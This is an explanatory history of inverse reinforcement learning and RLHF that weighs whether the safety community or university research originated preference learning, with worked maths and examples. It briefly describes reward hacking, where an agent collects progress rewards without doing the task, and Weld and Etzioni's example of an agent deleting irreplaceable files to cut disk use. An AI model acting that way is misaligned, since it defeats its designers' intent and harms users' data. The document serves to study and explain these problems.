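# Inverse reinforcement learning, university safety research and the question of who originated preference learning

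## Two accounts of where preference learning came from

Preference learning is a family of methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue goals inferred from what people do or judge to be good, rather than goals written by hand. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Before such training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and it may follow a question with a page of loosely related material. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites that result as a sign of how much RLHF mattered.

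Writers disagree about who should get the credit for RLHF. Some say it came from AI safety researchers, who feared that advanced AI would do great harm and built RLHF as a means of control. Others say it continued work that university researchers in machine learning had been publishing for years. Both groups refer to the same methods and often the same papers, especially a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

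### Rewards and how to learn them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more. A reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. If $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at time $t$, training pushes the agent to make the total

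$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

as large as possible, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Whatever the designer cares about has to get into $r$, because nothing else tells the agent what the task is.

Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, uses driving to show how hard that is. The designer would need to list everything that matters (stopping at red lights, staying off the sidewalk, avoiding pedestrians) and give each item a weight, down to how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. As an invented example, suppose a car loses one point for every second of delay and 60 points for running a red light, ignoring $\gamma$. At a light that stays red for 90 seconds, the car loses 90 points by waiting and 60 by running the light, so it maximises its reward by running it. If the designer raises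 the penalty to 10,000 points, the car waits at ordinary red lights, but it also waits for more than two and a half hours at a broken signal stuck on red.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the sensible steps that often lead designers to this point. A reward that arrives only on success gives the agent too little to learn from, so designers add rewards for signs of progress. Those signs usually accompany success but have no value in themselves, and an agent may find a way to collect these rewards without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

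Preference learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that an algorithm fits to evidence from people. The evidence can be demonstrations, ratings or comparisons.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, starts from demonstrations, or recordings of a person doing the task, and looks for a reward function that the recorded behaviour would maximise. Given enough human driving, an algorithm can estimate the weights that the designer could not write down. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. As Alexander notes in The Gradient, a function that gives zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because nothing the driver does could lower the total. Kaufmann and colleagues list further limits: somebody has to be able to do the task well, the agent struggles to outperform that person, and people often do not behave as they would want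 a machine to behave.

Ratings require less of the person. In TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone published in 2009, a human trainer scores the agent's actions as they happen, and the agent learns from the scores which actions to choose. The trainer doesn't need to be good at the task, but does need to score consistently from one day to the next.

A person making a comparison doesn't need a scale and only has to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got from two chatbots. Neither poem is correct in the way a president's name is, but a reader can still prefer one. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a given output, and RL then trains the system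 to score well on it. People can also make these judgements about tasks that nobody can demonstrate. In an example from The Gradient, an onlooker can easily tell whether a simulated robot is running properly, but could hardly specify the sequence of joint movements that would make it run.

Researchers called learning from comparisons "preference-based RL" before anyone called it RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to publications of 2021 and 2022, and they point out that the 2017 paper, which researchers now often cite as the seminal work on RLHF, used the older term. Someone who searches the literature for "RLHF" will therefore first find work from AI companies, while someone who searches for "preference-based RL" will find work from universities. This difference in terms may be the only reason for some of the disagreement about origins.

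### The two accounts, and people who fit both

According to the safety account, RLHF came from the safety community, meaning the people, organisations and funders who say they aim to prevent harm from advanced AI, above all catastrophe. They wanted systems that do what people intend, and they built RLHF as an early step towards that. *What just happened?* traces this history from agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments, through a series of papers on language models, to InstructGPT. Its author means the story as an accusation, because ChatGPT went on to draw many billions of dollars into AI development. The safety account is therefore used to blame the safety community as well as to credit it.

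On the academic account, RLHF came from universities, their staff and students, and the peer-reviewed venues and public grants that support them. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based RL, which two groups of researchers introduced independently in 2011. Lambert gives a broader history, describing RLHF as a convergence of the study of human preferences (in philosophy, psychology and economics), control theory and RL, and deep learning. His history goes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. This is fair as intellectual history, but it cannot settle a dispute over credit, because nearly everything in machine learning can be traced to the seventeenth century if one looks far enough back.

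The two accounts hardly contradict each other. The safety account is mostly about who did the work and why, while the academic account is mostly about what those people could build on. A more serious problem for both is that some of the most important contributors were academics motivated by safety.

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, belonged to both the academic and the safety camps. Filan (2021), introducing him in a podcast interview, says that he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. According to *What just happened?*, he was already doing significant alignment research by 2013, four years before he finished the doctorate. Russell also belonged to both camps. He helped to found IRL as a professor at the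 University of California, Berkeley, and from 2016 he led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre there.

Such cases are bound to occur, because the safety community is defined by its members' aim and academia by their institution. Some people belong to both groups and many belong to neither, which matters a good deal in this history because OpenAI and DeepMind are companies.

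### Five tests

The question is easier to handle as five separate tests of where a contribution came from: its motive, its contributors' employer, its funding, the people who made it and the ideas that went into it. A test separates the two sources if it assigns each contribution to exactly one of them.

A safety motive is a stated wish to reduce harm from advanced AI as a reason for doing a piece of research. Statements from the time deserve more weight than recollections, since anyone looking back after ChatGPT has credit to gain or blame to avoid. Motives can also be mixed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2022) that alignment was "critical to the mission of OpenAI", and the same article described an alignment problem in the company's only commercial product. Fixing it would please customers as well as serve the mission. The finished method doesn't reveal the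 motive either. *What just happened?* argues that very little in OpenAI's RLHF papers differs from what a far-sighted researcher who cared only about more capable AI would have done. If so, the motive test has to rely on what people wrote and said, which may have been for effect.

Employer is the easiest test to apply, because papers list their authors' affiliations. It is also the test where the division between academia and safety organisations fails soonest, because some employers are neither. A company laboratory is not part of academia, and a company that sells AI products is not a safety organisation just because it has a safety team.

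Research funding can come from outside the researcher's employer. A university researcher's salary may come from a public science grant or from a gift by a charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the paper lists the same affiliation either way. Funding also has to cover the computing time for RL and the wages of the people who make the comparisons.

The people test traces where contributors trained, who taught them, and where they went next. It favours academia because most machine learning researchers trained at a university. The test can therefore give academia some credit for nearly any paper, including those where universities' only contribution was to educate the authors.

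Citations are the obvious evidence of which ideas a piece of work borrowed, but they can mislead. Lambert observes that the RLHF literature hardly mentions IRL, although inferring a reward function from behaviour is closely related to learning a reward model. He attributes the gap mainly to the engineering path by which a stable form of RLHF emerged. A missing citation therefore does not show that two lines of work have nothing in common. The two groups of 2011 introduced the same approach independently, so similarity does not prove borrowing either.

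The tests can give very different results for the same work, as an invented example shows. Hana Lind earns a doctorate in robotics under a supervisor who has no interest in AI catastrophe. She comes to believe that advanced AI could escape human control, joins an AI company, and publishes a method for training robots from comparisons, giving that belief as her reason. Her learning rule comes from a 2011 university paper. A safety charity pays the people who make the comparisons, and a co-author's public research grant pays for the computing.

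| Test | Lind's case | Source it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She states a wish to keep advanced AI under control | Safety community |
| Employer | An AI company | Neither |
| Money | A safety charity and a public research grant | Both |
| People | A university doctorate in robotics | Academia |
| Ideas | A learning rule from a 2011 university paper | Academia |

Historians can disagree about whom to credit without getting any facts wrong, because Lind's reasons for doing the work came from the safety community and her method came from academia. Counting the rows would not settle the question. Academia leads by two to one, but splitting "ideas" into algorithms and mathematics would widen its lead. The employer row would also change from "neither" to "academia" if Lind had held a university post, even with the same reasons, grants and learning rule.

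### Classification and cause

All five tests classify what happened. They don't establish whether one source would have produced the result without the other, and the answer to that causal question can change while every row of the table stays the same. Suppose a rival team interested only in selling robots was six months away from Lind's method. Her work would still have a safety motive, but without that motive the rival team would have produced the method six months later. If nobody else was close, the classification would be the same, but the safety motive would have been indispensable.

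Two groups independently introduced preference-based RL in 2011, so the field would probably have had the idea that year even if one of them had never existed. Both groups still contributed it, and the history should include both contributions.

It also matters who the replacement would have been. Safety-minded researchers at AI companies often defended their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. *What just happened?* replies that this would probably have been, in most cases, another researcher with the same declared concern for safety. If that is right, individual researchers were replaceable, but the safety community as a whole may not have been. Similarly, even if a second academic group would have published an idea, that is no evidence that a company would have found it.

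Causal claims are also harder to check than claims about affiliations, grants or citations, because there is no record of what would have happened if a paper had never appeared. According to the essay, the past could have gone in many ways, which makes it easy for people to settle on the version that suits them. The best available evidence is indirect: which rival projects were already under way, what their members knew, and how soon they reached the same results.

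## Inverse reinforcement learning from 1998 to 2000 and the motives behind it

Inverse reinforcement learning got its name in 1998, but engineers had been working on much the same problem since the early 1960s. An engineer designing a controller normally starts with a measure of good performance and works out the best way to run the machine. In *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) started instead with an optimal policy, meaning a rule that fixes what to do in every situation, and asked what it was optimal for. In the RAND report version, which has the same title, they looked for the "criterion function or functions" that lead to a given policy. RAND is a research corporation, so even this early work was not done entirely at universities.

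A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, named this the inverse problem of optimal control theory. Given a control law (a formula that turns measurements into actions), he wanted to find every performance index for which that law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis only for systems that respond linearly to a single control, with every relevant quantity measurable and quadratic costs.

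A heater makes a simple example. Suppose its controller should keep down the total of

$$q x^2 + r u^2,$$

where $x$ is the distance from the target temperature, $u$ is the power in use, and $q$ and $r$ set how much each matters. An engineer who sees how hard the heater works for each degree of error can learn something about the ratio of $q$ to $r$. She can't learn the two numbers separately, because doubling both leaves the best control law unchanged.

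In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. That may be right for work under the name IRL, but Kalman had already asked for *all* the objectives that fit. Arora and Doshi also say that the two fields have different goals, with inverse optimal control recovering a mapping from situations to actions and IRL recovering a reward function. Kalman's problem does not fit that description, since he started with the mapping and wanted to find the objective.

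Economists had a similar problem in studying people. They treat a choice as evidence of utility, a number for how much someone values an option. If a commuter pays $5 extra for a train that gets her to work 30 minutes sooner, she values her time at at least $10 an hour. With enough choices at different prices and speeds, an economist can estimate the weights that commuters give to money and time. Discrete choice theory, the statistical study of such decisions, is close enough to IRL that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, covers both.

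The commuter makes only one choice, but a driver's choices also change the situations in which she will have to choose next, which makes them harder to analyse. Econometricians also had methods for this, called structural estimation of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Russell cited this econometric work when he introduced IRL, so he did not present the problem as wholly new.

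### Russell's question

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced IRL in three pages for a conference on the theory of machine learning. Much of the talk concerned a design for agents that learn in environments they can only partly observe. Russell also considered whether RL is a good model of how animals and people learn. Answering this requires knowing what reward the animal is supposed to be maximising, but researchers are not given its reward function.

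Wikiwand's *Apprenticeship learning* gives the usual statement of the problem. An observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment, including its body.

The statement takes for granted that the agent is optimising something, though the all-zero reward would fit even an agent that isn't.

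### When a reward explains a behaviour

Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell expressed the question algebraically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, or situation. They also assumed that the reward depended only on the state.

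Suppose there are $N$ states and the agent always takes the same action, $a_1$. This is less restrictive than it looks. If the agent prefers "left" in one state and "right" in another, the observer can relabel the actions state by state so that the preferred one always has the name $a_1$. The other symbols are:

- $R$, a column of $N$ numbers, the reward in each state.
- $P_a$, a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $i$ leads to state $j$.
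- $\gamma$, the discount factor as before, here strictly below 1.
- $V$, a column of $N$ numbers, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each starting state if it always takes $a_1$.
- $I$, the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged when it multiplies it.

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V.$$

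Collecting the $V$ terms on the left gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})V = R$, and therefore

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected number of visits to state $j by an agent that starts in state $i$, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the matrix by $R$ adds up the rewards from those visits.

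Now suppose the agent departs from its habit once, by taking another action $a$, and then goes back to $a_1$ for good. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so only the next state matters. The departure brings no gain from any state if

$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$$

in every component. A standard result that goes back to Bellman makes this enough. If no single departure helps anywhere, no other policy does better, however complicated it is. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

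$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Oh takes students at Seoul National University through the same steps in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward satisfies the condition exactly when it makes always taking $a_1$ optimal, so the condition describes every reward that could explain the behaviour.

A cat in a two-room flat shows how large that set can be. State 1 is the kitchen and state 2 is the study. From either room, $a_1$ takes the cat to the study (or keeps it there) and $a_2$ takes it to the kitchen. The cat always chooses $a_1$. Then

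$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \\ 0 & \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values of the two rooms are therefore

$$V_1 = R_1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} R_2, \qquad V_2 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} R_2.$$

Their difference is $V_2 - V_1 = R_2 - R_1$, and both rows of the condition reduce to

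$$R_2 \ge R_1.$$

The discount factor cancels out, so any reward function that makes the study at least as rewarding as the kitchen explains the cat's behavior. The cat might get 1 from the study and 0 from the kitchen, or 0 from the study and −1 from the kitchen. It might also get 0 from both, in which case it has no reason to prefer either room and happens to choose the study every time.

More observation in this flat will not help, because the observer already knows what the cat does in every state.

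The ambiguity would do little harm if the flat never changed, since all of these rewards are consistent with what the cat does. But suppose the owner opens a bathroom worth 0.5 to the cat. A cat that gets 1 from the study stays there, while a cat that gets 0 from the study and −1 from the kitchen moves to the bathroom, even though the two behaved identically before the new room opened. Similarly, a machine that has learned the wrong reward from a person could pass every test in familiar conditions and then pursue something the person doesn't want in new ones.

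### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Behaviour alone can't select a reward, so Ng and Russell added their own criteria for a good explanation. They wanted the observed action, $a_1$, to be clearly better than the alternatives, which rules out explanations where the agent is indifferent. For each state, they took the gap between the value that follows $a_1$ and the value that follows the best other action, then looked for the reward with the largest total gap.

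Two further pieces make this workable. The gap can grow without limit if the rewards can, so they set a bound $R_{\max}$ on the size of each reward. They also preferred simple rewards, with values other than zero in only a few states, and so subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes. The problem is then to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left[ (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right]_i \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |R_i|$$

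subject to the optimality condition and to $|R_i| \le R_{\max}$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity matters. A few extra variables turn this into a linear program, a kind of problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear and for which efficient methods already existed.

For the cat, with $R_{\max} = 1$, the expression to maximise is

$$2(R_2 - R_1) - \lambda(|R_1| + |R_2|).$$

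The answer is $R_1 = -1$ and $R_2 = 1$ if $\lambda$ is below 2, and zero everywhere if $\lambda$ is above 2, because the penalty then outweighs any possible gap. Ng and Russell suggested raising $\lambda$ to just below the value at which the rewards all become zero, which gives the simplest reward that still explains the behaviour.

The precision of the answer for the cat comes from the method, because nothing the cat did shows that it likes the study exactly as much as it dislikes the kitchen. Ng and Russell called their criteria heuristics, and The Gradient reports that they accepted that other criteria could be useful. Later researchers chose different ones, and according to IISc the choice has depended on the application.

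A table with one reward per state is impossible when the states are continuous, such as a car's position and speed. For these problems Ng and Russell described the reward as a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s) = w_1 \phi_1(s) + w_2 \phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(s),$$

where each $\phi$ measures something about the state and each $w$ is an unknown weight. They checked the optimality condition on a sample of states, since nobody can check infinitely many. A weighted sum of the chosen features may also be unable to make the observed behaviour exactly optimal, so they penalised violations of the condition where before they had forbidden them.

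Their last algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. It needs only recorded trajectories, or sequences of states that the expert passed through, and it works in rounds:

1. The algorithm averages how much of each feature the expert accumulates, with later amounts discounted. It does the same for a policy chosen at random.
2. It looks for weights under which the expert scores better than that policy.
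3. It uses ordinary RL to find the best policy for those weights and adds this policy to the list of rivals.
4. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every rival on the list, and repeats.

Each round requires a full run of RL, and the algorithm needs a simulator to try out alternative policies. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) told students that the original algorithm for this case was not very practical or efficient but was an important first step.

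The experiments were small. In one, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid to reach a reward in the far corner, and 30% of the time it moved in a random direction. Raising $\lambda$ made the estimated reward simpler. Another experiment used a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Ng and Russell tested the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid.

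In all of these experiments they wrote the true reward themselves and had a computer produce the behaviour. That is a sensible way to test an algorithm, because they could compare its answer with the true reward. But the "experts" were as good as the computer could make them, and no person or animal supplied any data, so the experiments could not show how well the method works on data from someone who makes mistakes.

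### The reasons the authors gave

In their abstract, Ng and Russell give two uses for IRL. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's behaviour. The other is finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

The second motive continues Russell's question of 1998. A course at McGill University (2024) refers students to the introduction of the 2000 paper for the examples of foraging bees and singing birds. Scientists had modelled both with RL, but they had to assume a reward. A bee may have to weigh nectar against flight distance and the risk from predators, and a biologist cannot know the weights before studying bees.

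The case for apprenticeship learning rests on Russell's argument, as Arora and Doshi explain it, that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment, such as more randomness in the outcomes of actions, can make a copied policy useless. The goal usually stays the same, so a machine that has learned the goal can work out a new policy.

Neither Russell in 1998 nor Ng and Russell in 2000 gave danger from AI as a reason for the work, so by the test of motive the founding papers of IRL do not belong to the safety community. They also look academic by the tests of employer and people, since both authors were at Berkeley and published at academic conferences.

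Russell did state a safety motive later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper he wrote with colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, begins with what an autonomous system needs if it is to "pose no unwarranted risks". For anyone who reads the earlier work with that sentence in mind, it is natural to assume that the concern was there from the start.

### Academics who already worried about objectives

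The two papers do not discuss the subject, but it had already been raised in a university. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, had warned about badly stated objectives four decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce nothing its makers did not put into it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to factors such as the pieces on the board, so that they fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

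Wiener thought such machines became dangerous when people had not fully communicated their purpose and the machine acted too fast or too irrevocably for them to step in. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who build such systems had better make sure the machine has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

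Wiener did not suggest that a machine could learn its purpose from people. The checkers program learned how to win, but its programmer still decided what counted as winning. IRL addresses the choice of purpose, which Wiener left people to make with care, so later writers understandably connected the two.

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is much closer to IRL in date and field. Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how to stop machines from causing harm while obeying orders. In one of their examples, a robot repairs a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

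They proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the agent to make some condition false, such as every file having a backup on tape, and takes priority over any order. A "restore" rule requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, for instance by recompressing files that it had to open, but orders override it. The planner checks each action's effects against the rules before adding it to the plan. If the agent is about to delete a file that has no backup, it can archive the file first or look for another way to free the space.

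Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that plays much the same role as a reward function. They decided against it because the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Rules were easier to compute with, but someone still had to write one for each kind of harm, since a rule about files does not cover oil on the road. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have formalised harm correctly. They wanted other researchers to take up the problem because they thought society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe.

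Their paper has an explicit safety motive in the ordinary sense, though the harms in its examples fall well short of catastrophe. A University of Washington research fund, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation funded the work. So in 1994, academics with public money could say openly at a leading AI conference that they were worried about what machines would do. This makes it harder to argue that Russell kept quiet in 1998 because nobody could express such worries in a respectable venue.

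At least three years before he named IRL, Russell had raised the broader question of where AI might lead. The last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he and Peter Norvig published in 1995, has a section headed "What if we do succeed?", about the consequences of achieving AI. A later edition discusses the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the problem of giving AI systems utility functions that stay friendly as the systems change.

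### Whether a concern held elsewhere counts as a motive

Someone who wants to credit the safety community with IRL could argue that the safety motive was present in 1998 but went unstated. Researchers leave many reasons out of their papers, especially ones that reviewers might think off the point, and a three-page abstract has little room for any. Russell had asked in print what would happen if AI succeeded. He then proposed a method for finding out what people want, and years later he used it in work on AI risk.

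This is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The textbook section shows that Russell had the general question in mind in 1995. It does not show that the question led him to IRL, and in 1998 he described a different route to it, through the study of animal and human learning. A recorded worry is not enough to establish a motive, because by that standard everything Russell published after 1995 would have a safety motive, including work unrelated to harm.

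Ng's later remarks also bear on the argument. Early in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, he told a conference that the worst case for AI was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Soon afterwards, in remarks quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to prevent AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, so he objected mainly to worrying about evil AI now.

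He kept this view for years. He made the same comparison at another conference, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil robots was hiding the more serious issue of lost jobs. In October 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him accusing large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

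Russell's concern outside the paper does not make *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* a safety paper, nor does Ng's dismissal of that concern count against it, though the same reasoning would support both inferences. Ng made his remarks at least 15 years later, and as a student he may have thought differently or not thought about the subject at all. His remarks do show that someone can help to found IRL and see no reason to work on the dangers that others later hoped it would reduce.

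A concern held elsewhere could reasonably count as a motive if something tied it to the particular piece of research. A letter or grant application from 1998 that gave the concern as a reason would be enough. Choices in the research that are hard to explain in any other way would be weaker evidence. Ng and Russell found that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves many objectives open. Someone who feared a powerful machine with the wrong objective would find this the most alarming result in the paper, and would probably want the machine to stay uncertain, or at least want to know how bad the outcome could be if it picked wrongly. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick one reward and went on, which is a reasonable choice for someone modelling bees or training a robot. That choice isn't evidence of a private worry about AI, though it doesn't rule one out.

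Kalman had already reached the inverse problem through control theory, and economists had reached a version of it through the study of choice. Neither needed a fear of advanced AI to find it interesting. Russell's stated reason, that a model of animal learning is incomplete without the animal's reward, is enough to explain why he posed the problem again, without assuming a hidden motive.

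## Reward and preference learning in universities from 2001 to 2014

The safety community and academia should be easiest to tell apart in this period. University researchers were building methods that learned from people, and they gave ordinary engineering reasons for doing so. Meanwhile, a few writers who feared superhuman AI were asking how a machine might learn human values. If the five tests cannot separate the two sources here, they are unlikely to do so for later years, when the same people belonged to both groups.

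### Learning from demonstrations

Ng and Russell had shown that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by not trying to find the true reward. A machine can drive as well as a person without knowing what the person values, as long as its driving produces the same amount of each thing the person might value.

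Like Ng and Russell, they treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The weights stay the same from moment to moment, so they can come outside the total:

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The list $\mu(\pi)$ records how much of each feature a policy $\pi$ accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's list. If the absolute sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1, then

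$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert.$$

A learner whose list is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's therefore earns within $\epsilon$ of the expert's reward, whatever the weights are. Suppose the expert spends 60 units of time in the right lane and 5 off the road, and the learner spends 59 and 6. The learner's reward is then at most one point lower than the expert's under any permitted weights.

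The algorithm works in rounds, much like Ng and Russell's last one, each time choosing the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The algorithm produces a set of policies, and the designer can pick one by hand or have the machine pick one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the expert's.

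On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than programs that copied the expert's actions. In a second experiment, one of the two authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, where both the author and the trained machine spent about 60% of their time. In the "nasty" style, the author tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the trained machine collided slightly more than the author did.

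Nobody had written down a true reward for any of the driving styles, so Abbeel and Ng had to judge the results by watching the car and comparing the feature totals. The method also depends on the features the designer chooses. If none of them measures cyclists, the machine learns nothing about cyclists from a driver who brakes for them.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite course and kept every candidate reward, giving each a probability. They started with a prior, meaning the probabilities before any observation, and updated it with each action of the expert. For the update they needed to know how likely an expert with reward $R$ would be to take action $a$ in state $s$. They assumed

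$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)},$$

where $Q^*$ is the total reward that the expert can expect by taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\alpha$ grows mistakes become rare.

The cat from the two-room flat illustrates the effect. The observer gives equal prior probability to three rewards: the cat likes the study one point more than the kitchen, likes both equally, or likes the kitchen one point more. At the chosen value of $\alpha$, a cat with a preference follows it 80% of the time. The observer sees the cat choose the study four times and the kitchen once.

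| Reward | Probability of the five choices | Probability of the reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Study better by 1 | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 | 72% |
| Both equal | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 27% |
| Kitchen better by 1 | 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.001 | 1% |

Under Ng and Russell's exact condition, the observer would have had to conclude from the one trip to the kitchen that the cat is indifferent, whereas here the trip only makes the observer less sure.

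Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine acting on these probabilities loses least, on average, by following the best policy for the average reward. A fixed policy's value is the reward in each state times the expected number of visits, summed over all states, so averaging the rewards first gives the same answer as averaging the values. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, in which the observer expects most rewards to be near zero and keeps only the most probable reward function.

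Ramachandran and Amir's experts were all simulated. Some were learning programs stopped before finding the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. On random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well a learned reward would work for a machine whose environment behaved differently from the expert's. This gap mattered because transfer to new conditions was Russell's main argument for learning rewards.

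The data became much more realistic when Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They objected that very different mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals, and that Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among them. Their own rule was to match the drivers' totals and otherwise commit to as little as possible. In technical terms, they chose the probability distribution over routes with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The result is

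$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a route, $f_\zeta$ lists its features, $\theta$ holds the weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route that is one point better is about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, an algorithm adjusts them until the model's expected feature totals equal the drivers', so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

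Ramachandran and Amir had also used an exponential, but they applied it to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues explained the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. If the first junction separates one route from the other two, which divide later, a rule that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each. A rule that assigns probabilities to whole routes gives each a third.

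They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and end points. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for a junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a program that chose the fastest route.

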